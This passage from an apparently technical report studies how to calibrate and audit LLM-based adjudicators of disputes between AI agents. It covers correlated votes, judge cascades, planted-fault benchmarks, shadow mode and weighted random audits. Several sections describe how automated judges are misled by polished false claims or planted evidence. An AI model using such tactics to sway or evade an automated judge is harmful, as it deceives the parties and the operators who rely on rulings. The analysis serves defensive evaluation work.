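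After the debate, accuracy was only 76.11%, but the debate itself seems to have done little harm and no good. The models changed just 88 answers after reading one another's reasons, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Undoing those changes shows that the three models were at 75% to 76% before the debate, already 5 to 7 points below their accuracy when working alone. Something else about those runs, perhaps their separate prompts, must explain most of the loss. The counts don't support Kota's explanation that confident but wrong models talked the others out of correct answers.

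To test routing, Kota sorted the questions by whether the three models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below 0.91.

| Votes | Average confidence | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | High | 563 | 97.87% |
| All three agree | Low | 415 | 75.42% |
| Two against one | High | 46 | 56.52% |
| Two against one | Low | 165 | 58.18% |

Confidence helped a great deal, but only when the models agreed. A system that ruled only on unanimous, confident answers would decide 47.4% of the questions and get about 98% of those right. If it ruled on every unanimous answer, it would decide 82.3% of the questions but get only 88.34% of those right.

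The cut-off of 0.91 is the median confidence on these same 1,189 questions, and Kota describes the routing analysis as post hoc. A median doesn't depend on which answers were right, so using it probably inflates the result less than searching for the best cut-off would. Still, the study did not test the cut-off on new questions. There were 12 errors among the 563 answers, which would put the error rate at no more than 3.4% with 95% confidence if the questions were independent. But the 1,189 questions come from only 703 markets, and answers to questions from the same market tend to be right or wrong together, so the real margin of error is wider.

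### Why agreement proves less than it seems to

If three models each get 82% of yes-or-no questions right and their errors are independent, about 99% of their unanimous answers will be correct. For Kota's models, 88% of unanimous answers were correct. The equal vote got 203 questions wrong, and the models had answered 114 of those unanimously.

The models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. On questions about companies, the weighted vote was right only 58% of the time, yet the models disagreed on just 20% of those questions.

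A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For Kota's three models, ρ is about 0.60, so n_eff is 3/2.2, or roughly 1.4.

Larger models don't remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were again worth only about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help much either, since the leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies as those of three Gemini models from Google.

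Adding five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number, a measure of how much independent information the votes carry, from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached by themselves. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be.

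Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent votes when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent votes. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. That explanation is less plausible for exam questions with one right option, such as those in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). There, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

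Models sometimes make the same error because the evidence they share is incomplete. One of Kota's questions was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of a television show in a given season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, and all three models answered no. A dispute system would have the same weakness. If the courier's original amendment message is missing from the grinder file, using five models instead of one will not make up for it.

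An operator can still use agreement to route cases if it measures how often unanimous rulings are right instead of calculating this from the number of votes. Disagreement is a more dependable signal. Kota's models were right on only 58% of the questions they disagreed on, so a person should review such cases.

### A cheap judge with a stronger one behind it

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, chose their confidence threshold before looking at the test results. They studied JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible verdict, without explanation. It costs about 4 cents per thousand judgments, compared with about $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When JEV's confidence falls below the threshold, the case goes to GPT-6 Astra, which judges it without seeing JEV's verdict. As in Jung and colleagues' cascade, cases escalate to a stronger model,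 and no human reviews them.

The main task was to pick the better of two answers to a question. JEV judged every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers averaged the two probabilities. For example, if JEV gave answer A a probability of 0.97 when A came first and 0.79 when A came second, the average would be 0.88, and with a threshold of 0.90 the pair would go to GPT-6 Astra. Reversing the order changed JEV's verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and its confidence when it judged the answers in their original order was below 0.90 for 92 of those pairs.

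Li and colleagues set the threshold using 96 pairs with known answers. They chose 0.90, the lowest threshold at which the cascade's accuracy was within two points of GPT-6 Astra's. They then applied it to 1,610 other pairs from the same two benchmarks, RewardBench and JudgeBench. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. In each JudgeBench pair, one answer is objectively correct, and the judge usually has to work out which. Later they ran the whole procedure live on 570 pairs from two new sets, with a separate threshold for each set.

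| Test | Pairs | Escalated | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 Astra alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, threshold 0.90 | 1,340 | 24.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| JudgeBench, threshold 0.90 | 270 | 64.8% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| Both together | 1,610 | 31.5% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% |
| Live: PPE, threshold 0.95 | 400 | 67.8% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Live: new JudgeBench pairs, threshold 0.99 | 170 | 89.4% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
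| Both live sets together | 570 | 74.2% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% |

On the 1,610 pairs, the cascade escalated 31.5% of cases, which contained 85% of JEV's errors, and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 Astra for everything. It scored 0.9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but faulty labels may explain part of that lead. A researcher who couldn't see the labels checked 29 RewardBench pairs on which the two models disagreed, and found GPT-6 Astra right on 17 and JEV right on 5. The other 7 were undecided.

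The table doesn't show how often JEV was wrong on the cases it didn't escalate, which an operator that escalates to people needs to know. At a confidence of 0.90 or higher, JEV was wrong on 1.8% of all the RewardBench pairs in the study and 5.7% of the JudgeBench pairs. The same threshold gave an error rate about three times as high on the harder benchmark.

In the live test, the cascade had to escalate 74% of the pairs to match GPT-6 Astra. It left 147 pairs to JEV, and the published figures imply that JEV got 9 or 10 of them (6% to 7%) wrong. The cascade matched GPT-6 Astra because that model was wrong equally often on the same 147 pairs. Matching a stronger model is therefore much easier than keeping the automated error rate low. If the alternative had been a careful human reviewer, thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 might still have been too low.

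### Setting the threshold from a hundred labels

The 0.90 threshold worked with GPT-6 Astra, but the same selection rule failed with GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge. The rule set the threshold at 0.70, and the cascade scored 4.8 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench, too few to reveal the problem.

Li and colleagues therefore tried a more cautious rule. For each selection pair, let d be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The simple rule accepts a threshold if the average of d is at least −0.02. The cautious rule requires

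d̄ − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

where d̄ is the average of d, s its standard deviation and n the number of pairs. The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the difference in accuracy.

On the 100 selection pairs from PPE, the cascade with a threshold of 0.90 was exactly two points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra, a loss the simple rule allows. The pessimistic estimate of the loss was 4.3 points, which is too large under the cautious rule, so the threshold under that rule was 0.95 instead.

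The researchers simulated both rules 2,000 times by drawing selection pairs at random from the RewardBench and JudgeBench data. The simple rule chose a threshold that lost more than two points on the remaining pairs in 40% to 50% of the draws. Jung and colleagues saw a similar result when they skipped the confidence bound in their cascade. With about 100 labels, the cautious rule cut this risk to about 5%, and setting a separate threshold for each benchmark cut it to 0.6%.

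100 labels are not necessarily enough for a dispute operator. The formula is least reliable when the test results look best. If the cascade and the stronger judge do equally well on every one of 100 pairs, s is zero and the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, but the exact bound from the previous section would only rule out a loss of more than 3%. The rule also doesn't limit the automated error rate. To limit that to 2%, the operator still needs at least 149 cases above the threshold.

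### Confident errors on polished answers

JEV's confidence worked less well when the wrong answer was written in a more elaborate style. On a benchmark that varies the style of answers separately from their content, the AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.84 when both answers had the same style to 0.76 when the wrong one was more elaborate. When its confidence was 0.90 or higher, JEV was wrong on 7.9% of the pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% of those in which the correct answer was. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy hardly changed with style.

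JEV's confidence was uninformative when the judge had to check general chatbot responses for false claims without any reference material. The AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance, while JEV's average confidence was 0.91. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 also had near-chance accuracy and were even more confident.

Both results matter for disputes because parties write their own claims. A shop with a good drafting agent could submit a long, orderly account of a delivery it got wrong, while the courier submits three short but true log lines. An operator can easily test for this by having a model polish the losing party's statement and checking whether the ruling or the confidence changes.

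Adding a stronger model doesn't repair every confident error, because the cascade never passes confident errors on to it, and it might make the same errors if it did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Li and colleagues, 2026) found that three low-priced language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Li and colleagues cite such errors as a reason not to let any automated judge alone make decisions with serious consequences.

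### Routing by what the judge can check

Another design ignores confidence and routes each finding by whether the software can test the evidence behind it. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a help service at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, where a chatbot answers questions from supercomputer users. The system attributes failures to software components instead of agents. When an answer fails, it picks one of five causes: missing documentation, a search that didn't find the right page, poor instructions to the model, the model itself, or a broken tool. A different team handles each cause, so a wrong attribution sends the repair to the wrong people.

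The system makes its initial attribution using the first rule that applies from a list of 28. An AI judge then searches the documentation and may disagree, but it can overturn the attribution only in seven classes of case, where it can independently check the evidence that the rule relied on. For example, if a rule attributes the fault to missing documentation, the judge can look for the page. If the judge disagrees in any other case, the system records the disagreement for a human, and the original attribution stands.

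Jiang and colleagues chose this design because the judge's confidence reflected how much evidence it had found rather than how likely it was to be right. The judge was often most confident when it agreed with the rules, and its verdict made no difference in those cases. The table shows how often each policy agreed with human experts.

| Policy | Development cases (99) | Held-out cases (45) |
|---|---|---|
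| Rules alone | 73% | 64% |
| Judge alone | 80% | 71% |
| Judge overrules if its confidence is at least 0.8 | 77% | 67% |
| Judge overrules only where it can test the evidence | 81% | 71% |
| As above, and its confidence is at least 0.7 | 82% | 71% |

The confidence rule did worst of the four policies that used the judge, but on the held-out cases it trailed the others by only two cases. The researchers applied the 0.8 cut-off to raw confidence, so the experiment is a good argument against trusting uncalibrated scores but doesn't show how a calibrated probability would have done. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show the restricted judge to be more accurate than an unrestricted one. They prefer the restriction because people can inspect the seven conditions and because it limits the damage if the judge gets worse.

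On the full set of 150 expert-labelled answers, letting the judge overrule in those seven classes raised agreement with the experts from 108 answers to 117 and made no correct attribution wrong. Two later changes to the rules and instructions added three answers each, bringing the total to 123. On the 52 answers the team kept out of development, all three changes together raised agreement from 35 to 40. The two later gains are small compared with the system's random variation. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning altered 9 of 171 attributions in one run and 11 in another. About two thirds of the 150 answers also had only one expert's label.

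This design is attractive for disputes because the parties could read and contest the rule. In the grinder case, an operator could let the software find the seller's agent at fault only if it had verified that agent's signature on the 10:09 amendment. If it had only the courier's log, the case would go to a person at any level of confidence. ADRP also reserves some questions for code, but it sorts them by the kind of dispute, while this rule depends on the evidence for each finding. An operator could require both a testable finding and a calibrated probability above the threshold. The last row of the table is the nearest equivalent, but its results are too similar to the others to show whether the combination helps.

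### What carries over to disputes

The share of cases that software could decide without escalating them varied with the difficulty of the material, from 75% on RewardBench to 11% on the new JudgeBench pairs. An automation rate achieved on lost parcels is therefore a poor guide to the rate for disputes over negotiated prices, and each kind of dispute needs its own threshold. The best attribution methods identify the right agent in about 70% to 75% of logs. JEV was roughly as accurate in the live test, and three quarters of the cases there had to be escalated. The comparison is loose, because attribution usually involves more than two possible answers, but an operator starting out should probably plan to send most disputes to people.

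Even at Kota's more favourable rates, 1,000 disputes would produce 474 automatic rulings, about 10 of them wrong, and leave 526 cases for review. If each case took the 27 minutes that experts spent on a Who&When log, the reviewers would need about 237 hours.

None of these studies had opposing parties. Kota's sources came from a neutral web search, and Kota notes that the study didn't test planted false evidence. All three models would have read a planted source, so they might well have agreed on the wrong answer. Each party to a dispute has a reason to plant false evidence, and cases where this worked would look like the unanimous, confident ones that the software decides without a human.

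The test questions also had clearer answers than disputes between agents. Kalshi writes its settlement criteria in advance, and JudgeBench uses problems with verifiable solutions, whereas experts sometimes disagree about which agent caused a failure. Only the help-service study asked people to attribute failures, and the best version it tested still differed from them on 27 of 150 answers.

Finally, the tests did not allow appeals. A shop that loses an automatic ruling may later present a message that the adjudicator never saw, and the tests do not show how often that would change the result.

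## Where do the cases for calibration come from?

An operator can take calibration cases from past disputes, make them by planting faults in agents' work, or collect them from its own live cases. No public collection of disputes between AI agents seems to exist. The evidence on planted faults comes from research on failure attribution. The best-documented use of past rulings is the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which handles disputes between people and firms.

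### What a usable case contains

A usable case contains only the evidence available when the adjudicator would have ruled. The grinder file later gained the courier's original amendment message because the human reviewer asked for it. If the operator leaves that message in the file for the test, the test measures how well the software does after a person has already solved the case. The operator should instead test the adjudicator on the early file and use the later evidence, including the message, to make the reference answer as accurate as possible.

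Kota took a similar precaution with the Kalshi questions by limiting the search engine to documents published up to one day after each market's resolution date. Kota also dropped markets that closed before May 2025, to reduce the risk that the models' training data included the outcome. The same risk applies to any past dispute that someone has written about online.

The answer used to check the adjudicator's ruling has to come from someone who hasn't seen that ruling. Otherwise, agreement between the answer and the ruling partly measures how persuasive the ruling is.

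The file should also record each agent's version, since a probability measured on old agents may not hold for new ones, and the terms in force on the day of the deal. If the shop's terms changed in March to require the buyer's agent to check shipping notices, identical logs from February and April could have different correct rulings.

### Arbitration awards

An award records who claimed what, what the arbitrator decided and, often, why. The American Arbitration Association has many awards. Its chief operating officer, Frank Rossi, said in *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, a December 2025 podcast, that it handles thousands of construction cases a year, including hundreds decided on documents alone. The association could also draw on the parties' briefs and arguments. Outsiders can rarely get these files because arbitration is usually confidential.

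The Association used this material to build an AI arbitrator, which it launched in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no live testimony. The software analyses the case and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator issues it. According to the Association's announcement, *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The Association's president, Bridget McCormack, said in *MAICON 2025 Highlights* that it had turned the awards into a "handbook to train the agents".

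Construction lawyers, arbitrators, law students and law professors tested each part of the process and gave feedback. One of the arbitrators, Mike Pipkin, recalls in *From Skeptic to Steward* that he validated the system's outputs during 2025 and saw the developers act on the group's comments week after week.

That is a good way to improve a product, but it doesn't produce an error rate. The Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* reports that in early tests the system resolved cases 20–25% faster and cut costs by 35% or more. Its launch notice, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), says that starting with a narrow set of cases let the Association validate the system's accuracy, but gives no accuracy figure. In the podcast, McCormack announced a white paper by John Choi, a WashU academic whom the Association had allowed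 to test the system. The useful result for calibration would be how often the draft matches an independent award at each level of confidence, on cases not used to build the system.

The 1,500 training awards can't supply that figure, because calibration needs cases that the developers didn't use to build the system. This excludes awards that went into a handbook of instructions as well as those that went into a model's training data. An institution that plans to automate should therefore set aside some of its past cases before development starts.

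Held-back awards would still show only what arbitrators decided, which may differ from what happened. Suppose arbitrators name the right one of two parties 90% of the time, and the software agrees with them in 95% of cases. The software could be right in between 85% and 95% of cases, depending on how often the arbitrators are wrong when it disagrees with them. Omer Er, a lawyer quoted in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, objects that the 1,500 awards contain historical human biases, which the system could entrench. Testing calibration on more awards of the same kind wouldn't reveal these biases. If arbitrators had tended to side with main contractors, software that reproduced that bias would match their awards and look well calibrated.

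Cases that the parties settle produce no award. Suppose an institution receives 1,000 disputes, 800 with clear evidence and 200 without. The parties settle 90% of the clear ones and 40% of the unclear ones, which leaves 80 clear cases and 120 unclear ones for the arbitrators. Software that is right on 95% of clear cases and 60% of unclear ones would be right on 88% of all the disputes, but on only 74% of the disputes that end in an award.

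Calibration can stay accurate without the settled cases if the confidence score already captures how clear the evidence is, because clear cases would then get high scores and their rulings would be right about as often as before. But parties also settle because of things they know that aren't in the file. A shop that has found the mistake in its own system will probably pay, and its case will never reach the calibration set.

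### Chargebacks, oracle claims and incident reports

A card chargeback starts when a cardholder asks the bank to reverse a payment. The case file records the amount, the date, a code for the reason (such as goods that never arrived), the evidence the merchant sent and who ended up with the money. Banks, card networks, payment processors and merchants hold these files, so a new operator would need to partner with one of them.

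Chargebacks are plentiful and often concern small purchases, as in the grinder case, but the code records only what the cardholder alleged. Many merchants don't contest small claims because a reply costs more than the sale, so they lose without anyone weighing the evidence. Keeping only the contested files removes those defaults but leaves a sample chosen by merchants who thought they could win. A chargeback also decides only between cardholder and merchant. In the grinder case, the courier might appear only as a tracking number, and the file could end with a refund without showing who changed the address.

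Challenged claims on UMA's oracle are much easier to obtain because the claims, challenges and votes are on a public blockchain, but they are rare. According to Kota, about 1.5% of proposals are disputed, so collecting 149 disputed claims would take roughly 10,000 proposals. UMA reports that 99.8% are settled without a vote, which implies even fewer cases with a voted answer. A voted answer is only the stakers' majority view, and an unchallenged claim may have no independent answer.

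Kalshi's settled questions avoid that gap because staff check every market, though the labels still record the exchange's judgement. The larger problem is that about two thirds of the questions in Kota's test concern politics, sport or entertainment, and they ask whether an event happened, not whose act caused a loss.

Incident reports can be a closer match, because some describe failures of AI agents and trace their causes. Anyone can read the published reports, but firms choose which incidents to publish, and serious or embarrassing failures attract more attention than routine ones such as lost parcels. The author may also work for the company at fault, and most reports omit the full logs.

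*DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for finding the root causes of faults in data systems, shows what would make an incident usable for calibration. It includes real incidents for which the system could be recreated before and after the repair. If the failure disappears with the repair in place, that is good evidence for the cause, whatever the original report claimed. The paper compares ten such incidents with its synthetic faults, a small number that suggests how scarce these cases are.

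Most of these records also describe disputes between people. A construction claim comes with contracts and lawyers' written arguments, while a dispute between agents might consist of three logs covering ten minutes. The faults differ as well. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tests for agents that repeat an identical call in a loop, wait too long for another agent's reply, or hand a task to the wrong agent. Good results on construction awards would be weak evidence that an adjudicator can recognise these faults.

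### Cases with a planted fault

An operator can instead create a failure whose cause it knows. For the grinder case, it would build a small simulated market with a buyer's agent, a seller's agent and a shipping agent, each with its own instructions, private log and clock. It would run the purchase until the parcel reached Mill Road, then repeat it with one change: at 10:09, the seller's agent sends Elm Street. Everything after that would run as usual. If the parcel went astray, the operator would know why, and could then instruct each agent to file a claim or a defence that served its own principal.

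The published datasets lack that last stage because they record teams working for one user. *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest dataset described here with labels for several kinds of error. The dataset, AEGIS, contains 9,533 failed runs from six agent systems on tasks in mathematics, coding, science, general knowledge and web research.

Kong and colleagues began with runs that succeeded. They set the agents' model, GPT-4o-mini, to behave as predictably as possible, so that a later failure would result from their intervention, not chance. A second language model then followed a plan that named one or more agents and the errors they should make. It either altered what an agent read before acting or replaced what the agent produced. In a coding task, it might add an infinite loop. The errors came from a list of 14 types that other researchers had drawn up from more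 than 150 real failures. Kong and colleagues kept only the altered runs that failed, and used each run's plan as its label.

Training on these runs made models better at attributing errors, both on AEGIS's own test set and on the human-labelled Who&When logs. So what models learn from planted faults carries over to natural failures to some extent. According to the paper's abstract, several of the trained models matched or beat commercial models at least ten times their size.

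A plan that names several agents shows less reliably which one is to blame. The label lists every error that the researchers planted, but one error can cause the failure while the others do no harm. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a method for improving the software around an agent's model, reports that two faults planted together made 81% of previously successful runs fail, more than either fault did alone. In some of those runs, neither fault may have been enough by itself. To find out which agent was decisive, an operator has to rerun the case with each fault removed in turn.

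*VERSE* also tests attribution on 1,354 runs with one planted fault each. The tested system listed about three possible kinds of fault per run, and the right one was among them 98.7% of the time. Its first choice was right in 62.0% of runs, and it named the exact step in 36.9%. Only the first answer counts for a ruling, as with MP-Bench's ranked lists.

Planting faults also lets an operator cover rare cases. An operator that sees one forged delivery notice a year can create 200 in an afternoon. It can also create disputes in which no agent is at fault, which the human-labelled benchmarks lack, for example by taking a run in which the parcel arrived and having the buyer's agent claim that it didn't.

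*When Agentic Executions Fail* describes a way of planting faults that would suit trade between firms. The researchers put interceptors at the points where an agent calls a tool or passes a task to another agent, so the agents' own code doesn't change. They keep a separate record of the type and location of each fault that fires. In the grinder simulation, an interceptor between the shop and the courier could alter the address in transit, which would make both agents' logs look suspicious even though neither agent was to blame.

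### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted faults can contain clues that reveal them. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined three sets of failures, including Who&When Pro, the larger successor to Who&When. Its creators planted an error by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue.

Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on the words of each step, without the task or the other steps, so it couldn't check whether a step contradicted an earlier one. From the wording alone, it found the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of them. On 3,276 runs of another system, the classifier found 95.2% of the errors using only the agent's written reasoning.

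ALFAgent's logs had another flaw. The agent's reasoning stopped at the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs, so anyone could find the error by looking for the last step with reasoning. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored 99.7% to 100%. When the researchers filled the empty fields after the error with plausible reasoning, the same models lost 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which hadn't trained on the labels, lost at most 9 points. An adjudicator calibrated on the original logs could report 99% confidence, which would be accurate for those logs, and still misjudge real disputes.

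*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests its attribution method on 1,750 multi-agent runs from Who&When Pro. It leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is nearly saturated. Clues like these may partly explain that saturation.

Another of the three sets, AFTraj, allows a direct comparison because its test set has 108 planted failures and 55 natural ones. The task is to name the first turn where the run went wrong.

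| Method | Planted | Natural | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Classifier on a small model's internal states | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1, no special training | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no special training | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The two trained classifiers did far worse on natural failures than on planted ones. If an operator had calibrated the classifier in the second row on planted failures alone, the classifier would have given its findings on natural failures an average probability of 78%, when 31% of them were right. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results dropped much less, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better on natural failures.

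The type of task may explain much of the gap. Every coding failure in the test set was planted, while most failures in tasks that required an agent to act were natural. When Xu and Gao compared only tasks of the second type, the second classifier's gap shrank from 46.9 points to 8.5, and with 68 failures the remaining difference could be due to chance. But in a separate experiment on 468 failures of this type, using the words of a turn in addition to its position, length and format still helped to locate planted errors but not natural ones.

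In *DataTrace*, by contrast, two of the three models did better on real cases than on synthetic ones. GPT-5 named the right cause in 43% of synthetic cases and 70% of real ones, GPT-5 mini in 19% and 45%, and GPT-4o mini in 11% and 10%. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but three models and ten real incidents are too few to prove much. The two sets had very different mixes of faults. The real incidents were almost all logic mistakes that raised no error message, while the planted faults included broken structures that often did.

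So the gap can be large, and an operator can't assume its direction. Weighting the synthetic cases to match the real mix helps only if both contain the same kinds of fault, and in *DataTrace* they didn't. Planted cases may still show which of two adjudicators is better, but calibration depends on the actual level of accuracy. Even rankings can change with the mix. In the AFTraj table, the second classifier leads DeepSeek V4 Pro only when planted failures make up more than 63% of the set.

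An operator can at least remove the obvious clues that a fault was planted. Zhao and colleagues propose testing for them with a simple detector that looks only for traces of the planting. If it can separate faulty runs from clean ones, the planting method has left clues. They also want people to check in a sample that the planted step looks like a real fault. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a dataset, CORRECT-Error, whose creators modelled synthetic failures on the distribution of real ones and had people verify them. Such modelling requires knowing the real distribution, and nobody yet knows it for disputes between agents.

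### Rehearsal on live cases

In shadow mode, the adjudicator rules on each new dispute, but its ruling has no effect and nobody involved sees it. A person decides the case as usual. The operator stores the adjudicator's ruling and confidence score with a timestamp before the person starts, then compares the two rulings. The operator then has the actual mix of claims, written by the actual agents, with a human ruling at every level of confidence.

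According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the human arbitrator currently reviews the software's summaries and its analysis of the key issues, then revises its draft award. This may well produce better awards, but it makes them poor evidence of how the software would do alone. Suppose arbitrators who hadn't seen the software's work would agree with it in 80 cases out of 100, and that seeing the draft persuades them in half of the other 20. The records would show 90% agreement. An operator with a threshold of 0.90 might then let the software rule alone on findings that an independent arbitrator would reject one time in five.

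This could become a practical problem for the Association. Rossi said in the podcast that some parties may eventually agree to accept the AI arbitrator's decision with no human involved. The Association could test how reliable such decisions would be by having a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases using the same case files, without seeing any of the software's work.

In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced its Resolution Simulator, which also produces rulings without effect. One party uploads its side of a dispute and gets a simulated decision, usually to help it decide whether to file or settle. These simulations can't serve as shadow cases because they lack the other side's evidence and there is no blind human ruling to compare them with.

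Shadow mode takes a lot of human time because a person has to decide every case. At the 27 minutes per log that Zhang and colleagues' experts needed, 500 disputes would take 225 hours. Shadow mode also can't show how parties will behave once they know that software alone decides the case. A shop that expects a human reader may not write its defence in the style most likely to get a favourable ruling from a language model.

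### Confident errors that nobody sees

Once the software starts to rule on disputes, humans no longer review every case. Suppose an operator receives 20,000 disputes, lets the software decide the 10,000 with high confidence, and escalates the 10,000 with low confidence. The operator can measure how often reviewers disagreed with the software on the escalated cases, but it has no human answers for the others, where the software's mistakes take effect. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision being tested also determines which cases get an answer.

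More escalated cases don't help calibrate scores above 0.90. A curve fitted to scores below 0.90 can be extended upward, but confident errors often have different causes, such as a missing message or a well-written false claim, and we can't estimate how common those are from the lower scores.

Appeals reveal only some of the wrong rulings. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 automatic rulings are wrong, and the losing parties appeal 100 of these and win. The operator sees 100 reversals and could report an error rate of 1%, when the true rate is 3%. The parties that lost in the other 200 cases didn't notice the error, lacked the evidence or found an appeal not worth the trouble. An appeal under ADRP costs $30, so nobody has much reason to contest a $30 loss.

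Appeals can also mislead an operator about who is harmed by errors. Suppose 140 of the 300 wrong rulings went against shops, which contest 60% of them, and 160 went against buyers, who contest 10%. The operator would see 84 reversals in favour of shops and 16 in favour of buyers. Adjusting the adjudicator to reduce reversals would probably favour shops, although more of the wrong rulings went against buyers.

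### What a 5% audit can measure

A random audit gives every automatic ruling a known chance of human review. If that chance is 5%, each audited ruling stands for 20, because 1/0.05 = 20. In general, where π is the chance that a person reviews a given ruling,

estimated number of errors = sum of 1/π over all the wrong rulings that reviewers find

The estimate is unbiased because each wrong ruling adds 1/π with probability π, which averages to 1. This is true however confident the software was and whatever caused the mistake.

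In the example, people review all 200 appealed rulings, so each has a weight of 1. The operator picks 490 of the 9,800 unappealed rulings (5%) at random to audit. These 9,800 contain 200 errors, so the audit will find about 10.

| Method | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals only | 100 / 10,000 | 1.0% |
| All reviewed rulings, unweighted | (100 + 10) / (200 + 490) | 15.9% |
| All reviewed rulings, weighted | (100 × 1 + 10 × 20) / 10,000 | 3.0% |

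The unweighted figure is much too high because appealed rulings, which are far more likely to be wrong, make up 29% of the reviewed cases but only 2% of all automatic rulings.

The audit's estimate is unbiased but imprecise. With 10 errors among 490 audited rulings, the true overall error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to just under 5%. The audit would take about 220 hours at 27 minutes a case. A smaller operator with 1,000 automatic rulings would audit about 50, and could easily find no errors even if 20 of the 1,000 were wrong.

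The chance of selection can vary, as long as the operator records it and it is never zero. An operator worried about its rulings against couriers could audit half of them and give each a weight of 2. But if it exempted every dispute under $30, no weighting could make up for the missing data on errors in those disputes. The selection should come from a random draw that staff can't override, because the recorded probabilities would no longer be correct if a manager swapped out awkward cases.

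The reviewers should also not see the software's ruling, for the same reason as in shadow mode. One way to do this is to put audited cases in the same queue as escalated ones, with the ruling and the score removed, so that reviewers can't tell which cases the software was sure about. Their mistakes will still count as the software's errors, or hide some of them, so a second reviewer should check the disagreements and a sample of the agreements.

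The same weights apply when the operator uses these cases to recalibrate. If it fitted one curve to 10,000 escalated cases and 490 audited ones without weights, the escalated cases would dominate the fit, although each group represents about half of all disputes. Giving each audited case a weight of 20 restores the balance. The weighting also matters for conformal sets, because an unweighted pool made up mostly of escalated cases isn't exchangeable with the disputes that arrive next.

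### In what order to use them

Synthetic cases are the sensible place to start, because they can cover forged notices, looping agents and false claims before any of these has cost a real party money. The operator can use them to find which kinds of dispute the adjudicator can't handle, but shouldn't use them to set the adjudicator's probabilities.

The next source is historical cases, which include the incomplete files and badly written claims that a simulation tends to leave out. An adjudicator that does well on planted faults but badly on contested chargebacks probably isn't ready for live cases. If simulated and historical cases give different accuracy figures, neither figure is a safe basis for a threshold.

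The final calibration should use shadow cases, some to fit the curve and choose the threshold and others to test the result. The operator can then let the software rule on the kinds of dispute that passed the test. The random audit can begin with the first automatic ruling and cover well over 5% of rulings at first, because a 5% audit of the first 100 would yield only about five cases.

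## What happens to the calibration when the agents change?

A calibrated probability stays reliable only while new cases resemble the ones used for calibration. When they differ, this is called distribution shift. Nobody seems to have measured how it affects rulings on disputes between AI agents, so the evidence here comes from a test of language models on 99 consumer disputes, from studies of models that review papers, mark essays and compare chatbot answers, and from statistical methods tested on share prices and safety data.

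### Five changes

New versions of the disputing agents harm calibration the most, because they can make correctly labelled old cases misleading. Suppose that when the old version of the seller's agent changed an address late, the cause was nearly always an outdated customer profile, so the adjudicator was usually right to blame the seller's agent. The new version changes an address only when the buyer's agent asks it to. The log line looks the same, so the adjudicator still blames the seller's agent with the same confidence, even though the buyer's agent is now often the cause.

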